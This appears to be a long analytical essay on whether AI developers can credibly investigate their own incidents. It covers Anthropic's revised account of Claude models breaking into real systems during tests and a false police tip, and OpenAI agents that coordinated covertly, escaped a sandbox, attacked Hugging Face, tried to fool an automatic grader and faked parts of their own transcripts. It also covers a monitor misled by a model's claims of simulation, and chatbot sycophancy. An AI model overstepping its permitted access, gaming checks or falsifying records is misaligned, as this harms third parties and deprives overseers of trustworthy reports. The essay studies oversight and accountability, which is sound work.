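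Aviation also has physical evidence and established standards that AI lacks. An airliner crash cannot be hidden, and a public body investigates whether or not the manufacturer wants it to. Boeing's engineers could check their design against written requirements, though some of those requirements were poor. An AI incident may leave no trace outside the developer's records, and developers have no agreed test for whether a model is safe enough to resume work.

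If governments create a certifying authority for AI, it will probably face the FAA's staffing problem from the start and may want to borrow the developers' experts. It would have to decide which judgements it must never delegate, and who pays and supervises the people who make the others. It could also require developers to hand over unfavourable test results even when no specific rule makes them relevant. Under such a requirement, the FAA could have read about the 10-second test, which Boeing recorded in six versions of an internal document.

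## Developers' incident accounts that were later corrected or disputed

After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing warned airlines about false sensor readings without mentioning the software that acted on them. AI developers have also published early accounts of failures that they later corrected or that others disputed. A correction may mean that the company had played the failure down, written in a hurry, or simply learned more. Anthropic's reports on the Claude break-ins are the best case for comparing these explanations, because the company published both versions of its account and much of the evidence behind the change.

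### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic attributed the three break-ins mainly to the models' belief that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Claude had concluded this, "arguably reasonably" in Anthropic's view, because the company had told it that there was no internet access. But Anthropic also reported that one model, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after recognising a real company, and that the lengths to which another, Mythos 5, went to publish a malicious package "fall short of ideal behavior".

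Early press coverage emphasized the network fault. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) put a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner near the top of the article, and Defense One (2026) also reported that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding.

Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain those actions. The institute's finding probably helped change Anthropic's diagnosis, although Anthropic credits its own fuller analysis. By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming "a failure of operational security" and two faults in the models. It published a full reassessment on 9 September, 41 days after the first report.

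| Anthropic's account in July | Anthropic's account in September |
|---|---|
| The failure was closer to an operational one than to an alignment one. | The models also showed biased reasoning and recklessness. |
| Claude believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. | Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. |
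| The newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. | In re-runs from the same point, that model usually carried on. |
| There were three incidents, the earliest in April. | There were four, the earliest in January. |

Anthropic defined biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness as persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. It also admitted that it had been wrong in July to make strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It still held that the break-ins would not have happened if the test systems had been sealed off as intended. The July finding about the network therefore stands, and the correction concerns how much blame the models deserve.

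### What the re-runs showed

Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, most of them trying to get its package onto PyPI. It tried dozens of ways to register an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. To test whether the model could tell that its environment was real, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time. They judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases during the original run.

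Staff then re-ran the model from just before it committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. With these signs, Mythos 5's output mentioned that the target might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. It stopped using its original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of re-runs.

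In July, Anthropic suggested that a simple fix might be enough, because Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. Later tests made this less certain. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, although the software running the exercise was designed to actively provoke bad behaviour.

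The most reassuring part of the July report was that the internal research model stopped on its own. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic also said in the July report that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. Its tests supported this, finding that the filters for hacking requests would have stopped all three. But another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When staff removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitor much as it had misled Anthropic's investigators in July.

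In the September report, Anthropic also admitted to a mistake in training. It had made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure. Staff suspected that this training made the model lazy, and they found the other version much more usable. Anthropic released the other version, partly to please customers, even though it scored slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now thinks this choice probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned. A company intent on minimising the failure could have left this admission out.

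For the September report, Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to grade the results, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic also reached conclusions that suit its business, including that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and that its newer models are better. Two of those newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of runs of the simulated exercise, respectively. They did so only when they said the environment was fake, which it was, so the figures are a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet.

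### The search that missed a break-in

The number of incidents was corrected after staff found a fourth break-in in transcripts that the July search had missed. They found it in August while assembling material for METR's planned review.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it. It then broke into an outside organisation's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information, stopping only when it ran out of computing budget.

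Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four cases, largely because the model tried to quit. But it also fits the July explanation poorly. The model never described its surroundings as simulated. It assumed that the systems it attacked were part of the exercise and never asked whether it was authorised to attack them.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

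Searching on that scale in July would have delayed the warning to the victims, so starting with a narrow search was defensible. Anthropic also wrote in July that its report reflected its current understanding and might change. However, readers could not have known from the report's figure of 141,006 runs that the list of tests with internet access was incomplete.

### Irregular's account

Irregular built the tests in which all four break-ins happened, and it sells such tests to several leading developers. It waited for the affected customers to make their disclosures and published its own account by mid-August. *Addressing Recent Incidents* deals mainly with the case in which Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular's staff had believed that no real organisation used the name, but their initial check had missed a little-known website. Models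 belonging to a few of Irregular's customers then attacked that website.

Some of the details suggest that the models were at fault as well as the test. Irregular had given them the target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs they stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, they attacked the real site "despite receiving no such instructions". Irregular nevertheless concluded that the incident revealed nothing notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any particular model, because the site's security was so weak that most frontier models could break in. The weak security means that breaking in took little skill, but it does not explain why some models attacked the site and others did not. Anthropic later found large differences between its own models in a simulated exercise, where the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12% for Sonnet 5 to 82% for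 Mythos 5.

Neither company has clearly explained how the internet connection came to be open. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the companies. Irregular wrote that internet access had been "unintentionally made available", but also that realistic tests sometimes need it, and promised to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers. Anthropic may have asked for a test without internet access and Irregular delivered one with it, in which case Irregular would need better checks. Or the companies may never have settled whether to allow access, in which case they would need a written specification that both approve.

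In July, Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was generous to Irregular, but it left the division of blame unexplained. The companies need each other, since Irregular earns money from developers and Anthropic uses Irregular's tests to decide how to release models. Their accounts are also not independent. Anthropic carried out its July review with Irregular, and Irregular says most of its findings match what it had already shared through joint work on its customers' disclosures. Their agreement that a setup fault caused the break-ins is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigators.

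### The false murder tip

In October, Anthropic and an affected organisation agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about seriousness and timing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around restrictions on data that required payment or a token. Some cases involved government websites. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

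Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models in the report, sent the false tip to Philadelphia police, claiming to remember seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had the model invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

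The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. Most of the delay came from poor monitoring, which is a different failure from keeping a known incident quiet.

As far as anyone knows, Anthropic described the impact accurately. The police website, not Anthropic, prevented the harm by marking the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator received it. If the tip had reached a detective, the same action could have wasted an investigator's time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. A company that rates incidents by the damage done will give a low rating to a dangerous action that happened to fail. The police were judging the risk to murder investigations, and had good reason to rate the incident as more serious.

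Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the Philadelphia police identified themselves. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) covers a police statement written before Anthropic's report came out, so the public had more than Anthropic's account. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

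### Corrections at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. It explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. It also disclosed that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had released the model anyway because the users who tried it liked it. The second account was consistent with the first, but it showed that what had looked like a purely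 technical error also involved a decision by people at OpenAI.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The company did not say who had made the change, but it promised to publish the prompts from then on.

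In July, Grok praised Hitler. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said the next day that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Three days later, xAI instead blamed a code update, which it said had reintroduced old instructions, including one not to fear offending people who are politically correct. xAI said these instructions had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. The historian Angus Johnston disputed this explanation on Bluesky, citing a widely shared antisemitic exchange that Grok had started, with no bigoted post before it. xAI was by then publishing Grok's prompts, so outsiders could see that it had removed a line encouraging "politically incorrect" claims, but they could not test its statement that the underlying model was not at fault.

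Microsoft's case concerns ordinary computer security, but an outside body examined the company's explanation in unusual detail. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and read the email of senior US officials. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft said the most probable explanation was that a system had crashed in 2021 and saved a copy of its memory containing the key, which the hackers later found through an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs showing the theft.

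The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, reported in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft had never found a saved copy of memory containing the key the hackers used. Microsoft admitted to the board in November 2023 that its September post about the intrusion was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would. The board could not establish how the hackers had got the key.

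### Minimisation, haste or new evidence

One way to tell minimisation from honest error is to check whether the errors consistently favour the company. An investigator who is merely rushed should sometimes make the company look worse than it deserves. All four corrected claims in the July table had favoured Anthropic, but this is weaker evidence of minimisation than it looks, because the claims came from only two errors. The first three came from trusting what the models had written, and the fourth came from an incomplete search. If each error had been equally likely to help or hurt the company, both would have helped it one time in four. Haste also tends to lower the count of incidents, because a rushed search is much more likely to overlook a break-in than to invent one.

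Anthropic has also made errors that made it look worse. It wrote in its September report that PyPI had taken about 90 minutes to remove the malicious package and that the internal research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems. The next day it corrected these to less than an hour and a single system, whereas the flattering errors in its July report stood for weeks. The September errors were small and much easier to check, so this comparison alone is unfair to Anthropic. Over many incidents, though, a company that consistently corrected unflattering errors faster than flattering ones would be showing bias, whatever its intentions.

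What the company knew when it published also matters. OpenAI's testers had voiced doubts before the GPT-4o launch, so the company already had the most embarrassing fact in its second account when it wrote the first, though the staff who rushed out the first post may not have known it. Microsoft has less of an excuse. By November 2023 it knew that its explanation was wrong, yet it left the explanation public for about four more months, a delay that new evidence cannot explain.

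Anthropic had the transcripts in July but had not yet run the experiments. It also quoted Mythos 5's remark that publishing the package would be "NOT okay", which gave readers a reason to doubt its conclusion. A company trying to hide the model's misconduct would probably have cut the remark. Most likely, haste and ordinary bias led investigators with a week to report to accept a welcome explanation from the model, which they examined properly only when they had more time and knew that METR would be looking at the same transcripts. Internal drafts and messages could help test this, as they did in the Vioxx lawsuits, by showing whether anyone had argued in July that the models were at fault and what happened to that argument.

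Outside pressure preceded most of these corrections, though it took different forms.

| Company | Time from first account to correction | What came before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41 days | The UK institute's report, preparations for METR's review, and Anthropic's own experiments |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o) | 3 days | Public complaints from users |
| xAI (July 2025) | 3 days | Public outrage at Grok's posts |
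| Microsoft | About 6 months | Repeated questions from a government-appointed board |

The table is weak evidence of how often developers get their first accounts wrong, because it contains only errors that somebody noticed. Nobody outside xAI has been able to confirm or refute its account of an unauthorised change in May 2025, so that account would remain uncorrected even if it were false. Counting corrections also penalises companies that keep investigating. Anthropic looks worse than a developer that never re-examined its first report, although Anthropic did more to find its mistakes. To measure the error rate, outsiders would have to choose incidents at random and reinvestigate them from the original records, as the Duke doctors did with the deaths in the Avandia trial.

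## The case that only developers have the access

The developer has most of the original records needed to reinvestigate an AI incident. Defenders of self-investigation argue that the developer should therefore investigate. They say that the evidence of what caused a failure is inside the company, and that nobody can safely take it out because it contains trade secrets, customers' data and working attacks. They also say that only the people who built the system know how to read the evidence, and that there is no time to brief anybody else while the system is still running.

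Each of these premises is largely true, but together they do not justify giving the developer every job in an investigation.

### What inside evidence can show

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued early on, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that testing a model from outside is too weak for a serious audit. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), observe its internal activity as it runs, and train it further. The researchers used "outside-the-box access" to mean access to code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

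Black-box testing can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but it cannot rule faults out and reveals little about their causes. Casper and colleagues also warned that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. Two years later, Anthropic made the mistake of trusting what Claude had written about being in a simulation.

Casper and colleagues wrote about audits in general, but the limits of black-box testing matter even more after an incident, when investigators need to find a cause as well as list faults.

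| Evidence | What it can show about a cause | What a tester of the public product gets instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whether the model repeats the action when restarted from the same point, and what happens inside it | Behaviour in new conversations, with the product's filters switched on |
| Earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) | When in training the behaviour appeared | The finished model |
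| Raw chains of thought | What the model wrote about its aims, and whether it noticed that an action was forbidden | The model's answers and its explanations of them |
| Training records | What the developer rewarded, and whether the model had practised the behaviour | Guesses based on the finished model |
| Infrastructure logs | Which safeguards failed, and which warnings reached staff | Nothing |
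| Staff memory | Why people dismissed a warning or let a run continue | The company's public statements |
| Computing power for re-runs | How often the behaviour recurs, and which details change it | As many tests of the product as the tester can afford |

The attack on Hugging Face shows why training records matter. OpenAI had trained the research model mainly responsible for the attack to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI disclosed that during this training, agents had an improvised message board and unintended internet access. In one training run that May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files it could not reach, and it tried to break through the block. The model may therefore have learned in training some of what it later did in the test.

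No outsider could have discovered this by questioning the model, because OpenAI never released it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was sold to the public, but it ran in the test without the filters applied to customers' requests, so an outsider testing the product would have been testing a different system.

Access to raw chains of thought changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, whose investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their task had no solution. The motive affects which fix would work, since better protection for the answers would do little to stop a model from trying to deceive its grader.

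Evidence from inside a developer can also be misleading. Some agents had found a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran, and METR found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. It also could not re-run the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

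*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. That is a good reason to include black-box testing in an investigation, but it doesn't establish when investigators need deeper access.

Casper and colleagues quote a claim Google made in 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. If Google was right, outsiders could investigate many incidents without the developer's help. A company that wants to keep outsiders away cannot consistently argue both that they don't need inside access and that only the developer has the access needed to investigate.

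### Whether the evidence can leave the company

Moving the evidence is dangerous. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Transcripts of a hacking incident may contain working attacks and victims' passwords, and if the incident happened during ordinary use, they may also contain customers' private conversations.

These are reasons to limit copying, but outsiders can study evidence without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely through an interface that never releases the weights. Auditors could also develop tests on a mock model for the developer to run on the real one. For full access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

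Remote access has unsolved problems. An auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from information that looks harmless, so someone would have to settle disputes over particular requests. But Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rivals regularly try to recruit them. OpenAI has since shown that on-site access is possible during a live investigation. It gave METR more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted.

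### Who can interpret it

Outsiders can misread evidence that insiders would understand. METR's investigators kept seeing the word PHASEONE on the agents' message board and took it for a stage in a joint project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to one that had directed much of the work. Some tests also depend on the developer's experience. To retrain a model, an auditor needs code and settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months refining.

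The amount of evidence was another obstacle. METR's team had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, as well as the transcripts, and left most of the reading to AI agents, which ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked on the inquiry and semi-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. His colleague Ajeya Cotra said the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this.

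These weaknesses are serious, but not all of them come from being an outsider. OpenAI's staff had the same mass of transcripts and could hardly have read them all without AI either.

A developer can also give outsiders expertise and equipment they lack. Nine OpenAI researchers answered METR's questions in some depth. The company also supplied about $400,000 in free computing credits and turned off the filters that had interfered with METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face had no such help when it began its own investigation. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

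An investigating body could instead hire people with the necessary skills, as METR did when it contracted Greenblatt. Former employees of the developer would know its systems best, though they might still own its shares or have friends there. Hiring also takes time, so a body that starts recruiting after an incident may be too late.

### How long the emergency lasts

Speed is the best reason for the developer to take charge at first. In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. An outside body would have needed control of OpenAI's systems to do this.

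But the investigation lasted much longer than the emergency. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, more than five weeks later. In that time METR's team agreed terms, made three visits and wrote a report, which it published the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI had to contain the agents itself because it needed to act quickly, but that doesn't explain why a developer should determine the cause alone.

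Hugging Face responded before the developer, OpenAI, did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected them to the attack.

### What outsiders found without inside access

Victims have evidence that developers lack. Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events by 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of its later, more detailed timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's investigators recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer that the agents had hijacked as a base. They traced the attack from one system to the next by matching these logs with their own server logs and decrypting most of the hidden code. They also found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed connected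 with hacking tests.

The timeline was not wholly independent, because OpenAI contributed to it (Fortune, 2026). It also left a gap that Hugging Face's logs could not fill. On 28 July the software developer Simon Willison was still waiting for OpenAI to explain in more detail how the agents had escaped their test environment (Willison, 2026).

The independent researchers who exposed the German wiki takeover had less to work with. They had about 18,000 posts by agents using 3,700 names, but no chains of thought, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). It was unclear from the posts what the agents' task had been. Ars Technica said it was probably a test of hacking ability. The researchers, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026), instead described a web-search task in which the agents were supposed to read the internet but not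 write to it.

Once the posts were public, other people could look for similar ones. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an AI researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and repeated phrases. He was sharing new sites within hours, and a group he belongs to has traced likely agent activity to at least 14, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

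Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes some of the researchers' findings. Agents made almost 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and exchanged more than 100 messages elsewhere about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. They also used access keys left exposed online to collect public crime figures from an FBI site. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University recorded tens of thousands of their visits to a single news address, along with their queries and someone's access key.

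Such discoveries can reveal that an incident happened and that it spread further than the company disclosed, but not how much remains hidden, because searchers find only agents that left public traces and kept recognisable habits. Linking the agents to a company is also harder without its records, since anyone could imitate the agents' names and phrases. The traces also do not show what in training produced the behaviour. When Reuters reported on the additional sites, OpenAI had not publicly explained how or why its agents had used them as message boards.

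### Separating the jobs

An investigation involves holding the evidence, analysing it, writing the finding and deciding what to publish. The developer has a strong claim to holding the evidence, because copying the weights would be dangerous and its own systems produce the logs. But it does not need sole control over which records to keep or delete.

The developer's staff are also essential to the analysis because they know the system and can run the tests, but they do not have to work alone. Whoever chooses the tests can influence the result, as Merck did when it chose how to count deaths in the Vioxx trials. Outside investigators therefore need to be able to request tests and see all the results.

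Writing the finding means deciding which explanation the evidence supports and how certain it is. An interest in the outcome can do the most damage at this stage. The people who built the system can correct factual errors in a draft without deciding its conclusions. Similarly, aviation regulators let a manufacturer's engineers prepare a safety analysis but can reject it.

A defender of self-investigation could reply that even fair outsiders may reach the wrong conclusion if they have only a few weeks' experience with a system. That is a good reason for the developer to publish its own account and say where it disagrees with theirs, but it doesn't justify making the developer's account the only one.

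Confidentiality is the only premise that directly concerns publication. It justifies removing a working attack or a victim's password from a report, but not keeping the whole incident secret. Some of the secrets also belong to other people. The private data that OpenAI's agents took came from Hugging Face and its users, who may disagree with OpenAI about what the public should know.

Another problem with the argument from access is that a company is not a single investigator. The employees with the access and skill to study an incident may not have the power to decide whether the company investigates it. Gizmodo recounts a Reuters report in which anonymous sources said that some of the OpenAI researchers who knew about the German wiki wanted to study it further, but others at the company, including some of its lawyers, stopped them. OpenAI denies the claim about its lawyers.

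## The outside inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders into its offices to study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked with them under contract. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing for free. The terms of their visit determined much of what they could find.

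The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but between 8 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, by METR's count. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

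Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined it anyway. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

### The questions

OpenAI had announced the incident on 21 July, so METR had no part in deciding whether it counted as an incident, but it did negotiate the inquiry's scope. On 28 July METR published a post about what outsiders should ask after an incident like this, and the next day it agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six closely matched questions in the post and covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

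METR concluded that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the way the test requires. OpenAI's own figures also support METR's conclusion. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The question was therefore worth asking, but it also suited OpenAI, because replacing a bad test is easier than fixing a badly trained model. The two sides postponed three topics from METR's post that concerned the model itself: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation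 and repairs.

METR does not say in its report who proposed each exclusion. Some were probably made for practical reasons, since the original plan was for three people to spend two days on the premises. But the exclusions also limited what METR could learn. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from each other so readily. METR could not follow this up because training was out of scope.

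### The dates

OpenAI chose the period from 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that an agent had first gained administrator access to the internal software server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Hugging Face's records support the July date, but METR could not check the June date.

These dates are reasonable for an inquiry into the attack alone, but they leave out the earlier weeks when the agents developed their habits. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May and had used the server to reach the internet by 26 May.

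The inquiry's end date also excluded a later incident. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to the same server, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI disclosed in its own report that this model came from the same family as Astra, then its next model, although the later stages of its training were different. METR named only two models, which is probably correct for the attack on Hugging Face. But someone who read only METR's report would not learn that a model related to a forthcoming product had also broken its limits less than a week later.

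Nearly all the evidence came from the last seven days of the agreed 18-day period. For the first 11 days, METR saw one transcript and no messages, and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. OpenAI wrote that it had preserved the storage of the server it rebuilt in July, so some of the messages wiped from the board may still exist.

### Three visits

METR's investigators had to ask for data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The conclusions they could draw changed as they received more data.

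| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then about 1.2 million on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 1.2 million | How agents reasoned about ethics and what they wrote to each other about, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | About 1.2 million | The order of events, how the large joint projects worked, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

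Most of the entries were fragments of files, which is why 1.2 million of them amounted to only about 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. That was a sensible way to find the busiest attackers, but it could not show how many others there were. To find out, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could find the agents behind only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated the transcripts' coverage at roughly 30%.

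METR had already asked OpenAI for a much fuller set of records on 3 August, and had offered to publish sooner without them if the report clearly described the gaps. OpenAI chose the quicker option, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble. On 12 August, after it had the result of the larger test, OpenAI offered a more complete set after all.

The new transcripts came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This method was easier to trust than the first because it did not depend on anyone's idea of what an attack looked like. When METR repeated its test on the larger set, it traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author.

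The third visit also revealed that at least 96 transcripts contained commands or results that an agent had faked. METR had earlier delegated a search for deception to an AI model, which missed this. If METR had published after the second visit, readers would have had no warning that some transcripts were partly false.

OpenAI deserves credit for repeatedly inviting the investigators back, since each invitation enabled them to write a more alarming report about its own models. But it could also have ended the inquiry after two days, and METR would have had no right to object.

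METR accepted several other things on trust. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction, although it found that many were missing small pieces for technical reasons. The nine researchers it interviewed in depth explained how they had assembled the data and how they understood the agents' behaviour. METR had no mandate to investigate the decisions OpenAI's staff made before the attack.

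### What METR could publish

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and general terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. As a safeguard, METR would state at the front of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important that the text did not acknowledge. In the published version, METR reported no such cuts.

It did acknowledge several others. In a private version for OpenAI, METR had quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked the passages where it was unsure what the agent had meant. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also removed some details of the agents' budgets, the size of the experiments, and how it had trained and used the research model. A rival could probably learn something from such details,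 but the training details are also relevant to the cause of the incident.

OpenAI's comments went beyond redactions, and after reading them METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Corrections help the reader, but a change of emphasis is harder to assess because it can make a report sound milder without altering any facts.

METR acknowledged in a footnote that its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. It said this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions, but that the investigators stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

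They were partly worried about the public interest, since a harsh report could mean that the public learns less next time. But METR also wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. An organisation that depends on being invited back has a secondary interest even if nobody pays it, much as advisers paid a flat fee still favoured their clients in the company-sale experiment.

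Few reviewers would have volunteered this, and it makes METR easier to trust in general, but it does not help readers interpret the report. The students in Cain's coin-jar experiment could not correct for a bias that their advisers had disclosed, even though they knew its direction and which number it affected. METR's readers do not know which sentences to adjust. METR could have shown them by listing the changes OpenAI asked for and its response to each.

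### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as METR's. Forlini counted 37 pages in OpenAI's report and 91 in METR's, but OpenAI's covers more subjects.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, mainly from 7 July |
| What the agents wrote | Short descriptions and an invented example | Direct quotations and paraphrases |
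| Staff's response to early warnings | Brief account | Out of scope, apart from a few dates |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | Described, including 19 July | Mostly out of scope |
| How training contributed | Examples and trends | Out of scope |
| Repairs | Detailed plan | Out of scope |

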